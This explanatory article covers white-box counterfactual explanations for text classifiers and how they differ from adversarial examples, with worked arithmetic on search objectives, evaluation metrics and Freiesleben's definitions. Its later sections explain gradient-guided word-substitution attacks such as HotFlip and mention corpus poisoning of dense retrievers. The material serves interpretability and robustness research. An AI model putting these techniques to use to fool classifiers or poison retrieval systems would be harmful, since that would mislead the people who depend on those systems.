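# White-Box Text Counterfactuals and How They Differ from Adversarial Examples

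## What is a text counterfactual, and what is white-box access?

A text counterfactual is an edited version of a text, as close as possible to the original, that receives a different prediction from the same model. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "positive" and "negative". Since the two texts differ in only a few words, the difference indicates something the prediction depended on. Researchers use such pairs to explain individual predictions, debug classifiers and find shortcuts that a classifier learned from its training data. Some methods find the edit using only the model's predictions. White-box methods also use the model's weights, gradients and internal representations.

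Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, give the example of a sixty-word review of an episode of the detective series *Columbo*. The reviewer calls the plot ingenious and two supporting actors excellent, and writes midway through, "This is one of the best Columbo episodes ever." A classifier built on the language model BERT labels the review positive. Replacing only the word "best" with "worst" changes the prediction to negative.

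In this review, changing one superlative was enough to change the prediction, despite the surrounding praise. A human reader of the edited text would probably suspect a writing mistake. Pope and Fern often saw the same pattern in film reviews and suggest that the classifier may respond to a few sentiment words and ignore most of the rest. A single pair shows only that one change was enough in one context.

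### The parts of a text classifier

A classifier of this kind first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the token. The network uses these embeddings to compute a score for each class, typically a probability between 0 and 1, and predicts the class with the highest score.

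The decision boundary is where the prediction changes from one class to another. In a continuous space it is a surface, but a surface is hard to picture for texts, so Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define it as a partition of all possible texts by label. The local boundary around a text x consists of all texts x′ within some distance ε of x, together with their labels. Their definition uses correct labels, but it also works for a model's predictions. A counterfactual is then a text within ε of x that has a different predicted label.

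Searches for such neighbours often use three tools. The gradient of a score contains one derivative for each number in each embedding, which is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. A masked language model, which has learned to predict hidden tokens from the surrounding words, can propose words that fit a gap. Beam search builds edits one change at a time and keeps only the best few partial edits at each step.

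### The search problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, put the search into one formula. They were writing about automated decisions such as loan approvals, with data in tables, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, carry the same objective over to text. In general form it reads:

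$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda \cdot \text{loss}(f(x'), y')$$

Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, f is the model, and y′ is the target class, which the edit is meant to make the model predict. The distance d measures how much the edit changes. The loss measures how far the model's output on the edited text is from the target; Wachter and colleagues use the squared difference. λ sets the relative weight of the distance and the loss.

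In this made-up example, a sentiment classifier gives a ten-word positive review a score of 0.10 for "negative", and there are only three options. The distance is the share of words changed, and the loss is the squared gap between the "negative" score and 1.

| Option | Distance | "Negative" score | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.10 | **0.081** | 0.810 | 8.100 |
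| Change one word | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.109 | **0.190** | 1.000 |
| Change three words | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.303 | **0.325** |

With λ at 0.1, the objective is lowest when the review is left unchanged, which explains nothing. At 1, it is lowest for the one-word edit, which flips the prediction. At 10, it is lowest for the three-word edit, although the two extra changes only make the classifier more confident in a class it already predicted. A larger λ therefore produces a more confident flip but a bigger edit. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

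Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss on a fixed set of examples. The counterfactual search uses a closely related formula, but it adjusts the example and keeps the weights fixed. Any optimiser that can train the classifier can therefore run the search, at least where the inputs are continuous numbers.

### Possible worlds and contrast cases

The word "counterfactual" comes from philosophy. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) traces the idea to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who around 1970 proposed that a sentence of the form "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues applied this to sentences about decisions, such as one saying that an applicant who did not get a loan with an income of £30,000 would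 have got it with £45,000.

Lewis uses closeness between worlds to determine whether a counterfactual is true. With a classifier, we can check this by running the model on the edited text. An enormous number of counterfactuals will be true, including unhelpful ones such as "had the review been a different review altogether, the prediction would have been negative", so closeness is used to select one worth stating. Freiesleben notes that Lewis himself conceded that similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his account. The search formula has the same weak spot in its distance function d, which someone has to choose.

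Text counterfactuals also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, start from the finding that human explanations are contrastive, meaning that they answer "why p and not q?" rather than just "why p?". The explanation for the same answer can therefore change with the alternative. In one of their examples, the question is where to find a clean pillowcase that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". The explanation for choosing the drawer over "on the bed" is that the pillowcase is not in use, while the explanation for choosing it over "in the laundry hamper" is that the pillowcase is clean.

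An edit can carry the same information. If we delete "not" from the question, the answer becomes the bed; if we change "clean" to "dirty", it becomes the hamper. A map that only highlights the important words doesn't specify the alternative answer, which is the main reason Ross and colleagues give for preferring edits.

### White-box access, and the trouble with words

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a paper on an early method for attacking text classifiers, describes the white-box setting as one of "complete knowledge of the model". Someone with white-box access can compute the score of any text and the gradient of that score, and can read or alter the vectors inside the network. Black-box access only allows submitting inputs and reading outputs. Developers normally have white-box access to their own classifiers, but an outsider who queries a commercial model normally does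 not. Pope and Fern list the need for white-box access among the limitations of their method.

The title of the Wachter paper, "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", can mislead readers about how counterfactuals are found. A counterfactual explanation mentions only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show its recipient the inside of the model. But the search for it may use the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues searched with ADAM, a gradient-based optimiser that is standard for training neural networks.

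Gradients make the search easy for images. An image is still an image after one pixel is brightened by one per cent, so an optimiser can take hundreds of tiny steps, each in the direction that the gradient gives. But a slight shift in the embedding of "good" produces a vector that belongs to no token in the vocabulary. Replacing "good" with another word requires a larger change, and the gradient is only a rough guide to its effect because gradients describe the effect of small changes.

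Wachter and colleagues met a small version of this problem with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. The data set recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They therefore fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and kept the closer solution. Trying every value works for one variable with two values, but a sixty-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow 1.8 million single substitutions and about 1.6 trillion pairs.

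The result must also be a text that somebody might write. Discussing images, Wachter and colleagues remark that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a solution as being close to the original. Small changes can push an image slightly outside the range of real images without anyone noticing. In text, such errors are easy to see. For example, a search guided only by the classifier's score may put a noun where a verb belongs.

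### Flip rate, minimality and fluency

Evaluations mostly report validity (whether the prediction changes), minimality (how small the edit is) and fluency (whether the result reads as natural language). *Macro* (2026) uses these three measures for counterfactuals in several languages and defines them much as earlier papers did.

The flip rate, also called validity, is the share of inputs for which a method succeeds:

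$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x'_i) = y'_i\big)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A method that flips three reviews out of four has a flip rate of 0.75. Pope and Fern report a failure rate, which is one minus the flip rate and here would be 0.25. In *iFlip*, a method that has a language model revise its edits over several rounds, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use a formula that counts any change of prediction. With two classes, their formula is equivalent to the one above. With four news topics, an edit meant to change the prediction to "Sports" that changes it to "Business" instead counts as a success under their formula and as a failure under the one above.

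The flip rate does not depend on how a method edits the text. A method that replaced every positive review with "I hated it" would score close to 1. A high flip rate also does not show that the edited text's true label, the class that competent human readers would give it, is the target class. Checking that requires other judges. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared several judge models with human raters on 45 counterfactuals, and even the best judge had an average discrepancy of 22.78% from the humans. This problem does not arise when the aim is to explain one particular classifier, because the relevant label is that classifier's own output.

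Minimality is a matter of distance. Ross and colleagues use the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and divide it by the length of the original:

$$\text{edit distance} = \frac{\text{fewest word edits from } x \text{ to } x'}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, illustrate counterfactuals with "I liked the movie" and "I hated the movie". One word in four changes, so the distance is 0.25. The *Columbo* edit also changes one word, and its distance is 1/60, or about 0.017. Averages from data sets with short and long texts are therefore hard to compare. (Papers also differ in direction: McAleese and Keane subtract the distance from 1, so that higher is better.)

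Edit distance gives every word the same weight. Swapping "the" for "a" counts as much as swapping "best" for "worst", and inserting "not" counts as one edit even though it can reverse a sentence's meaning. Partly for such reasons, some newer work, including *Macro* and *iFlip*, instead measures the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole original and edited sentences. This captures closeness of meaning, but it is an awkward fit for counterfactuals because an edit that turns praise into blame has to change the meaning. A good score on either measure does not prove that no smaller edit would have worked.

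Fluency is how natural the edited text is. It affects how far the explanation can be trusted, as well as how easy the text is to read. A classifier learns from ordinary sentences, and *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that its predictions on fragments such as "movie bad" are unreliable. If an edit leaves the text ungrammatical and the prediction flips, the bad grammar may have caused the flip.

The usual estimate is perplexity, which comes from a language model, often GPT-2, that assigns each token t a probability given the tokens before it:

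$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Big)$$

If the four words of "I liked the movie" have probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. If the other probabilities stay the same, replacing "liked" with "hated", at probability 0.01, raises the perplexity to 11.9, while replacing it with the noun "hatred", at probability 0.00002, raises the perplexity to 56.

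Ross and colleagues prefer a ratio. They hide each token of a text in turn, have a masked language model predict it, and average the losses. They then divide the edited text's average by the original's. The ideal ratio is 1.0, and an original loss of 2.0 with an edited loss of 2.1 gives 1.05. Using a ratio keeps a clumsy original from counting against the edit.

Either way, the estimate measures how predictable the text is, which can differ from how much sense it makes. Letter case alone can change the estimate. Pope and Fern found higher perplexities for edits against BERT than for edits against RoBERTa, a similar model, and attributed the difference to their BERT working in lower case while GPT-2 distinguishes capitals. A method can also get a low perplexity by writing a new, blander text. In McAleese and Keane's comparison on short film reviews, Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 that its developers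 trained further to write counterfactuals, had the lowest perplexity and also kept the least of the original wording.

The three measures trade off against each other. Wang and colleagues observe in their survey that a strict limit on edit size tends to lower the flip rate. Looser limits tend to reduce fluency when the method works by substituting words. Filtering also distorts comparisons, because a method that discards its ungrammatical outputs before scoring will look more fluent than one that submits everything. The flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the explanations.

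### Style transfer and contrast sets

Two other kinds of rewriting resemble counterfactual editing. The first, style transfer, rewrites a text to fit a given style, such as a negative tone, and tries to change every phrase that carries the old style. In the *Columbo* review, it would also have changed the phrases about the ingenious plot and the excellent actors. A counterfactual search stops as soon as the prediction flips, and the text it leaves unchanged is also informative.

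To build contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues ask a data set's creators to make small edits by hand to its test examples, typically changing the true label. The creators do this without consulting a model, so that the edits do not reflect one model's quirks. One edit makes a negative film review positive by changing "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and saying that the film connects deeply with its audience rather than failing to connect. A classifier passes a contrast set only if it labels every example in it correctly.

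In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave crowd workers a similar task. The workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding needless changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest", and three stars to eight. The paper calls the results counterfactually revised, so the literature also uses the word for edits made without a model. Two workers revised each review, and the positions they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. People given the same instructions mostly edited different parts of a review, which is a reason to doubt that a text has one natural counterfactual.

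A classifier can fail on a contrast set by keeping its old prediction after the true label has changed. Edits from a white-box search cannot reveal this fault, because the search succeeds only when the prediction changes. The true label of the edited text may change too, or it may stay the same, as most readers would probably judge it does in the *Columbo* case. An edited text is an adversarial example only if the model's prediction for it is wrong.

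## How does a counterfactual differ from an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that changes the model's prediction to one that doesn't match the true label. The best-known ones are photographs with added noise, invisible to people, that makes an image classifier name the wrong object with high confidence. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2014, mainly as a security problem. They construct one by looking for the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction, which is also how Wachter and colleagues construct a counterfactual.

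Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that both searches solve the problem set out in the previous section. The true label does not appear in that problem, so x′ can solve it whether the model is right or wrong to change its prediction. They ask how the same computation can give a loan applicant a useful explanation but produce only baffling mistakes on images.

### Distance, realism, meaning and aims

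Wachter and colleagues discuss DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, and call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". But they note that attacks on images usually make tiny changes to very many pixels, while a person can only take in an explanation that changes a few things. For explanations, they suggest measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable typically varies in the data, because this favours changing few variables. They also doubt that images altered by these attacks are realistic enough to count as possible worlds.

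Browne and Swift reject both reservations. Jiawei Su and colleagues could make a network choose at least one wrong class for most images by changing a single pixel. The change was sparse and visible, but it was not an explanation. As for realism, some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so they can occur in the real world.

Their own answer is that the inputs differ in meaning. An applicant understands what "income" is, but nobody learns much from the redness of one pixel, although both are numbers in a vector. As a hypothetical example, they explain an image label using a hidden unit that usually responds to hubcaps. If the unit's activation had been 0.87 instead of 0.32, the network would have labelled the picture "car" instead of "building". Such explanations require hidden units with known meanings, which researchers have found only in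 some cases.

This account is hard to apply to text. Browne and Swift count letters and characters as raw data, along with pixels and sound samples. But words carry meaning, so the account implies that edits to whole words work as explanations, even if a sentiment classifier changes its prediction when "movie" replaces "film". Freiesleben makes a similar objection with tables. In his example, a loan applicant gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The change is a trick, even though "number of pets" is as easy to understand as "income".

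Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, distinguish the two by their aims. An attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, while an explanation should change few features, resemble the training data and suggest something the person can act on. Freiesleben agrees that people usually have these aims but denies that the aims can define the two terms. Attackers may also want realistic inputs, which attract less suspicion, and someone may ask for a counterfactual to learn how to deceive a system. If aims defined the terms, the same text could be a counterfactual for one person and an adversarial example for another.

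### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben builds his definitions in steps. An *alternative* to x is any input with a different prediction. An *ε-alternative* is an alternative whose distance from x is less than ε. An input is *misclassified* if the model's prediction for it differs from its true label, which usually comes from human experts. He then defines a counterfactual c and an adversarial example a as follows:

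$$\text{counterfactual:} \quad d(x, c) \text{ is minimal subject to } f(c) \neq f(x)$$

$$\text{adversarial:} \quad d(x, a) < \varepsilon, \quad f(a) \neq f(x), \quad f(a) \neq y_{a,\text{true}}$$

In a targeted version of either, the new prediction must also be one particular class.

By definition, an adversarial example is misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A counterfactual also has to be the closest alternative, while an adversarial example only has to be within a distance that the attacker chooses. Attackers may even prefer more distant inputs because they tend to fool other models as well.

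Closeness matters more for explanations because a needless change looks like a cause. Suppose a bank tells a rejected woman that a man with a higher salary would have received the loan, when the higher salary alone would have been enough. She would conclude that her gender counted against her. Freiesleben nevertheless considers misclassification the more important of the two differences. An alternative that is slightly further from the original input than necessary may still be a relevant explanation, but nobody can attack a system with an input that it classifies correctly.

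His main argument for separating the concepts is a thought experiment in which a perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The classifier gives the correct label to every image that has one. Starting from an image of a handwritten 3, the search can still find a nearby image with a different prediction, such as a 9 that looks similar to the 3. That image is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example because no image can fool this classifier.

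The closest image with a different prediction could be a scribble that is neither a 3 nor a 9. The argument still holds in this case, because a scribble has no true label and so the classifier cannot be wrong about it. However, the argument does not establish how often counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ for real classifiers, which do make mistakes.

Neither class contains the other. The 9 is a counterfactual that is not adversarial. If a one-word edit is enough to flip a prediction, a two-word edit that also flips it is not a counterfactual, but it is an adversarial example if the new prediction is wrong and the attack allows two changes. By Freiesleben's definitions, adversarial examples are a subset of the alternatives. He later blurs this by describing them as special cases of more distant, misclassified counterfactuals, and other authors have cited him as saying that they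 are a subset of counterfactuals.

He also explains why the same search mostly yields mistakes on images and sensible explanations on tables. The training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes are few and far apart. The nearest image with a different prediction is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images. Tables have fewer variables with simpler relations between them, and a distance that favours few changes tends to leave those relations intact. A review has an enormous number of possible neighbours, as an image does, but a reader can judge each changed word. A search on text should therefore return some mistakes and some sensible explanations.

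### Four edits to one review

Our example is a made-up review, "A dull film from start to finish", which any reader would call negative. Distance is the number of changed words, and an attacker may change at most one. The table shows four edits to the review, with different imagined classifiers where necessary.

| Edit | Prediction | True label | Counterfactual? | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
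| "dull" to "gripping", which flips the prediction | negative → positive | negative → positive | yes | no |
| "film" to "movie", which flips the prediction | negative → positive | stays negative | yes | yes |
| "dull" to "gripping", which fails to flip it | stays negative | negative → positive | no | no |
| "dull" to "boring", which corrects a wrong prediction | positive → negative | stays negative | yes | no |

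The edit to "gripping" is a counterfactual because no smaller edit flips the prediction. The new prediction is correct and matches a reader's judgment, so the edited text is not an adversarial example. The edit shows a developer that changing the adjective was enough to flip the prediction for this sentence.

Replacing "film" with "movie" also changes one word, so it is equally a counterfactual. The review is still negative, so the new prediction is wrong and the text is also an adversarial example. If both edits change the same classifier's prediction, the review has two counterfactuals at the same distance, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

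A distance based on meaning would break the tie. "Film" is closer in meaning to "movie" than "dull" is to "gripping", so the swap to "movie" would be the smaller change. Strictly, the "gripping" edit would then no longer be a counterfactual. This is awkward for text, because the more closely a distance follows meaning, the more it favours edits that flip the prediction without changing the true label. On a correctly classified review, those edits are adversarial examples.

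When "gripping" fails to flip the prediction, the classifier is wrong about the new text, but the text is neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial example because both require a changed prediction. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) does count such inputs as adversarial. It calls them *obstinate* adversarial examples and uses *fickle* for the usual kind, in which the prediction changes but the true label does not. One of the paper's classifiers predicts whether two questions are duplicates. Given "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" and a similar question, it predicted "duplicate" with 92.2% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in the similar question raised the confidence to 97.6%. Changing "digital" to "digitized" instead flipped the prediction to "non-duplicate".

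*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) links obstinate examples to the hand-edited reviews and contrast sets described in the previous section.

Reducing one of these faults can worsen the other. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then attacked it by swapping in synonyms, which should preserve the label, or one antonym, which should usually change it. After ordinary training, the synonym attack succeeded 37% of the time and the antonym attack 57%. Training on texts with random synonym swaps cut the synonym attack's success rate to 11% but raised the antonym attack's to 63%, because the model had learned to ignore small changes, including some that mattered. A training method that also pushed apart the internal representations of a text and its antonym version brought the rates to 26% and 34%. These rates depend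 on assumed labels, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. For example, replacing "race" with "competition" changes the meaning of "the whole race of human kind".

The edit to "boring" corrects a mistake, since the classifier had called a negative review positive. The edit is a counterfactual and may help a developer find what caused the error, but it is not adversarial because the new prediction is correct. Pope and Fern compared their counterfactual method with attacks from TextAttack, a software library that skips any text the model already gets wrong. Their own method tries to flip every prediction. Their classifiers were right on about 97% of short film reviews, so TextAttack skips about 3% of them. On a task about whether a passage answers a question, it skips 7% to 9% of the inputs.

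Definitions of "adversarial" also differ on whether the original prediction must be correct. Suppose the classifier calls the dull review positive and, after the change to "gripping", calls it negative. Both predictions are wrong. Freiesleben counts the changed review as adversarial because he does not require the original prediction to be correct. Chen and colleagues do require this, so they would not count it. When there are two classes and the original prediction is correct, Freiesleben's definition agrees with Chen and colleagues' definition of a fickle example, because if the prediction has changed and is now wrong, the true label must have stayed the same.

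### Perturbation size and plausibility

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change rather than by misclassification. Their gradient search moves an input step by step towards a target class. An intermediate version counts as adversarial if no single feature has changed by more than ε. A version counts as a finished counterfactual once the model gives the target class a high enough probability. They train the model on both kinds, and the search for counterfactuals supplies the adversarial examples with almost no extra computation.

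This works for their purpose, but it changes the meaning of the term, because an intermediate version may not have flipped the prediction yet. It also suits numbers better than words. Their experiments use tables and images of digits, in which a feature can change by one per cent. Even the smallest edit to a review replaces, adds or removes something a reader can see. If distance is measured by the number of words changed, replacing "film" with "movie" is as large an edit as replacing "dull" with "gripping".

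Recent work on images tends to use plausibility. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) states that adversarial images often meet the formal requirements of a flip and a small distance but are not plausible, because they exploit weaknesses of the model instead of changing anything that a person would recognise. *CounterFlow* (2026) calls the plain closest flip an adversarial example and adds a condition for counterfactuals. The edited image must be sufficiently probable among real examples of the target class:

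$$q_{y'}(x') > \varepsilon$$

Here q_{y′} is the distribution of real inputs with label y′, and ε is a minimum probability instead of a distance.

That subscript matters a great deal for text. "A dull movie from start to finish" is an ordinary sentence, so a test of general plausibility would accept it. But it is improbable among positive reviews, so the condition in *CounterFlow* would probably exclude it. The condition works because it depends indirectly on the true label, through a collection of correctly labelled examples. A language model's fluency score has no such connection to the label, so it cannot separate the "movie" edit from the "gripping" edit.

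### When two methods return the same solution

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied how similar the outputs of actual methods are, whereas the debate so far concerns what the words mean. They compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

Their analysis assumes that near the input the model's score behaves like a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the gradient and the decision boundary lies at a score of 0. Moving along w is then the most direct way to change the score, and the shortest edit that reaches a target score s is:

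$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The Wachter method returns this edit when its settings make the edited input reach the target score exactly. DeepFool uses the same formula with s = 0, so it gives the same edit if the target is the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack moves the input by c·w, where c is a setting, and it matches the others if c equals the fraction in the formula.

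For example, suppose w is (3, 4), the score is −5 and the target is 0. The fraction is 5/25, or 0.2, so the edit is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A Carlini–Wagner attack with c = 0.2 produces the same edit. With c = 0.1, the attack produces an edit half as long, which is 0.5 away from the first edit and does not flip the prediction.

For settings that do not match, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper bounds on the distance between the solutions. The bounds depend on the size of the gradient and on how far the original score is from the target, so the solutions should be more alike for inputs near the decision boundary.

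They also compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with an attack called NAE. Both use a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic data, and both search for a nearby code whose output flips the prediction. They have the same objective if they share the generative model and C-CHVAE does not hold any features fixed. Their solutions can still differ because the searches may stop at different points. If the searches stop at distances r₁ and r₂ from the original code, and a change in the code can grow by a factor of at most L in the output, then:

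$$\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \leq L\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

Each solution lies within L times its own search distance of the original, so the two cannot be further apart than the sum.

The experiments used 5,000 synthetic points and three real datasets: Adult, with census records of 48,842 people; COMPAS, with records of 10,000 criminal defendants; and German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications. Every pair of solutions stayed within its bound, although the bounds were looser on Adult, where the gradients were larger.

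Pawelczyk and colleagues then checked whether the methods made their largest changes to the same features. For a neural network on COMPAS, the average rank correlation was 0.97 between the Wachter method and DeepFool, but 0.71 between the Wachter method and NAE. Between C-CHVAE and NAE, it rounded to 1.00. A method's search procedure was a better guide to its output than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

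Part of this similarity comes from the experimental set-up, which used Euclidean distance and let every feature change. It included neither the sparse distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend nor the limits on what a person can change that Verma and colleagues emphasise. The comparison also did not check the true labels, so any solution DeepFool produced counted as adversarial, even if the new prediction was correct. The results therefore do not conflict with Freiesleben's definitions, under which many of these solutions might not be adversarial.

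The evidence also comes from tabular data, not text. The algebra could apply to a search over embeddings, which are continuous, but the search must then map its result to actual words, and two methods that reach almost the same vector can still produce different words.

### Texts without an agreed label

If adversarial examples differ from other flips in being misclassified, the distinction requires a true label. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, because they are unrealistic or because experts disagree, and that such inputs cannot be adversarial under his definition.

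Reviews often fall into this group. Suppose "slow" replaces "dull" in the made-up review and the prediction becomes positive. Some readers take "slow" as a complaint, while others would use it to describe a film they admired. Anyone can confirm that the edited text is a counterfactual by running the model, but there is no fact about whether it is an adversarial example. The *Columbo* review with "worst" in place of "best" is also a counterfactual, and it is an adversarial example as well only if readers agree that it is still positive.

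Browne and Swift describe a deeper version of the problem, in which there is no correct answer independent of the model. An image shows a particular digit whatever a model predicts, but when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the model's output is the decision. A classifier that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject" would be in the same position. Its decisions could be unfair or foolish, but calling them misclassified requires an outside standard, such as the judgment of a panel of recruiters, and the choice of panel may change the answer.

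Judging the change instead of the label can preserve part of the distinction. Readers may disagree about whether a lukewarm review is positive, yet all agree that replacing "film" with "movie" should make no difference. Freiesleben similarly proposes treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that affect the prediction without justification. He adds that this would normally require a causal model of the subject, which is very hard to obtain. Common sense may be enough for a pair of synonyms, but not for a change from "dull" to "slow", because people disagree about whether that change is relevant.

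### What purpose adds

Freiesleben defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples without referring to their purpose, but his definition of an explanation includes something like a purpose. A counterfactual is an edited input, while a counterfactual *explanation* presents that input in a way a person can understand. An adversarial example does not have to be presented to anyone.

The change from "film" to "movie" could serve a developer or an attacker. A developer who sees both versions with the changed word highlighted learns that the classifier reacts to a word that should not matter. An attacker who wants a hostile review to pass as praise would submit only the edited version. The text and the prediction are the same in both cases, so purpose cannot determine whether the text is an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues mention a broader usage in which the term covers any input that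 somebody crafts to confuse a model. Under that usage, a failed attack would count as an adversarial example, but an identical text that a reviewer wrote innocently would not.

Purpose determines which edits people look for and which they discard. An attacker has to discard the "gripping" edit, since it turns the hostile review into real praise. A developer can keep it, and may want both edits, because together they indicate that the classifier responds to both a relevant word and an irrelevant one. Pope and Fern write that adversaries must avoid changing how a human would classify the text, while counterfactuals have no such requirement. They still want counterfactual edits to be grammatical and plausible, but their reason is to learn how the model treats naturally occurring text.

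White-box access is more realistic for developers than for attackers, but according to Freiesleben, research on attacks has tended to be white-box and research on explanations black-box. When Pope and Fern wanted to compare their white-box method with earlier ones, they could not find any counterfactual methods with open-source code, so they took attacks and removed the rules meant to keep the true label unchanged.

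## How can gradients guide edits to discrete text?

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, is one of the attacks that Pope and Fern adapted. It works on real tokens throughout and uses the gradient to predict which substitution will change the classifier's score most. Continuous relaxation instead temporarily replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, so that an ordinary optimiser can adjust the weights in small steps. *PivotAttack* (2026), a paper on attacks that use only a model's predicted labels, still names HotFlip, the relaxation method GBDA and the later TextGrad as its examples of white-box attacks on text.

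### Ranking every substitution with one gradient

HotFlip starts from one-hot vectors. A token's one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b takes 1 away from entry a and adds 1 to entry b. The gradient gives the rate at which the score s rises with each entry, so the estimated effect of the swap is the difference between two of its numbers:

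$$\Delta s \approx \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_a}$$

The network first multiplies the one-hot vector by its table of embeddings, which picks out the token's embedding e. By the chain rule, each derivative above equals the dot product of that token's embedding with g, the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate becomes:

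$$\Delta s \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues define s as the loss on the true label and look for the swap that raises it most, because an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong prediction. A counterfactual search can instead define s as the score of the target class.

Suppose a classifier gives "A dull film" a score of −1.5 and predicts "positive" for scores above 0. Each embedding has two numbers instead of several hundred, to keep the arithmetic short. The embedding of "dull" is (−1.0, 0.2), and the gradient at its position is (0.8, −0.4).

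| Replacement for "dull" | Embedding | Change from "dull" | Estimated gain | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | (0.5, 0.1) | (1.5, −0.1) | 1.24 | −0.26 |
| "great" | (1.2, −0.3) | (2.2, −0.5) | 1.96 | 0.46 |

For "great", the gain is (0.8 × 2.2) + (−0.4 × −0.5) = 1.96. Both words raise the score, but only "great" should flip the prediction.

One backward pass yields the gradient at every position. A matrix multiplication then ranks all 1.8 million single substitutions in a sixty-token review. Trying them all would take a forward pass for each. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, includes HotFlip because the gradient used to choose the swap also shows which tokens the prediction is sensitive to.

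In *OutFlip*, Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021) use the ranking in reverse. They replace the most important word in a chatbot request with an unrelated one from the 1% of the vocabulary that should raise the loss least, and keep the new text if the classifier still assigns it to the old category. They then use these texts, which resemble the obstinate examples of the previous section, to train classifiers to recognise requests that fit no category.

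### How accurate is the estimate?

The estimate is not exact, because a swap between two words is a large step. For a step δ in the embedding, the full change in the score is:

$$s(e + \delta) - s(e) = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes along the step. HotFlip uses only the first term. The terms it leaves out grow with the square of the step's length or faster, so the estimate tends to be worse for distant words. In the example, the step from "dull" to "great" has length 2.26, and the step to "fine" has length 1.50, so the estimate is less reliable for "great", the word that should flip the prediction. If the second term came to −0.6 for "great", the real score would be −0.14 and the prediction would stay negative.

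Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the ranking from running the model. They tested dense retrievers, which search a collection of documents by comparing embeddings of queries and passages. The gradient ranked the best token first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. Ten random guesses from a vocabulary of about 30,000 would include the best token about 0.03% of the time.

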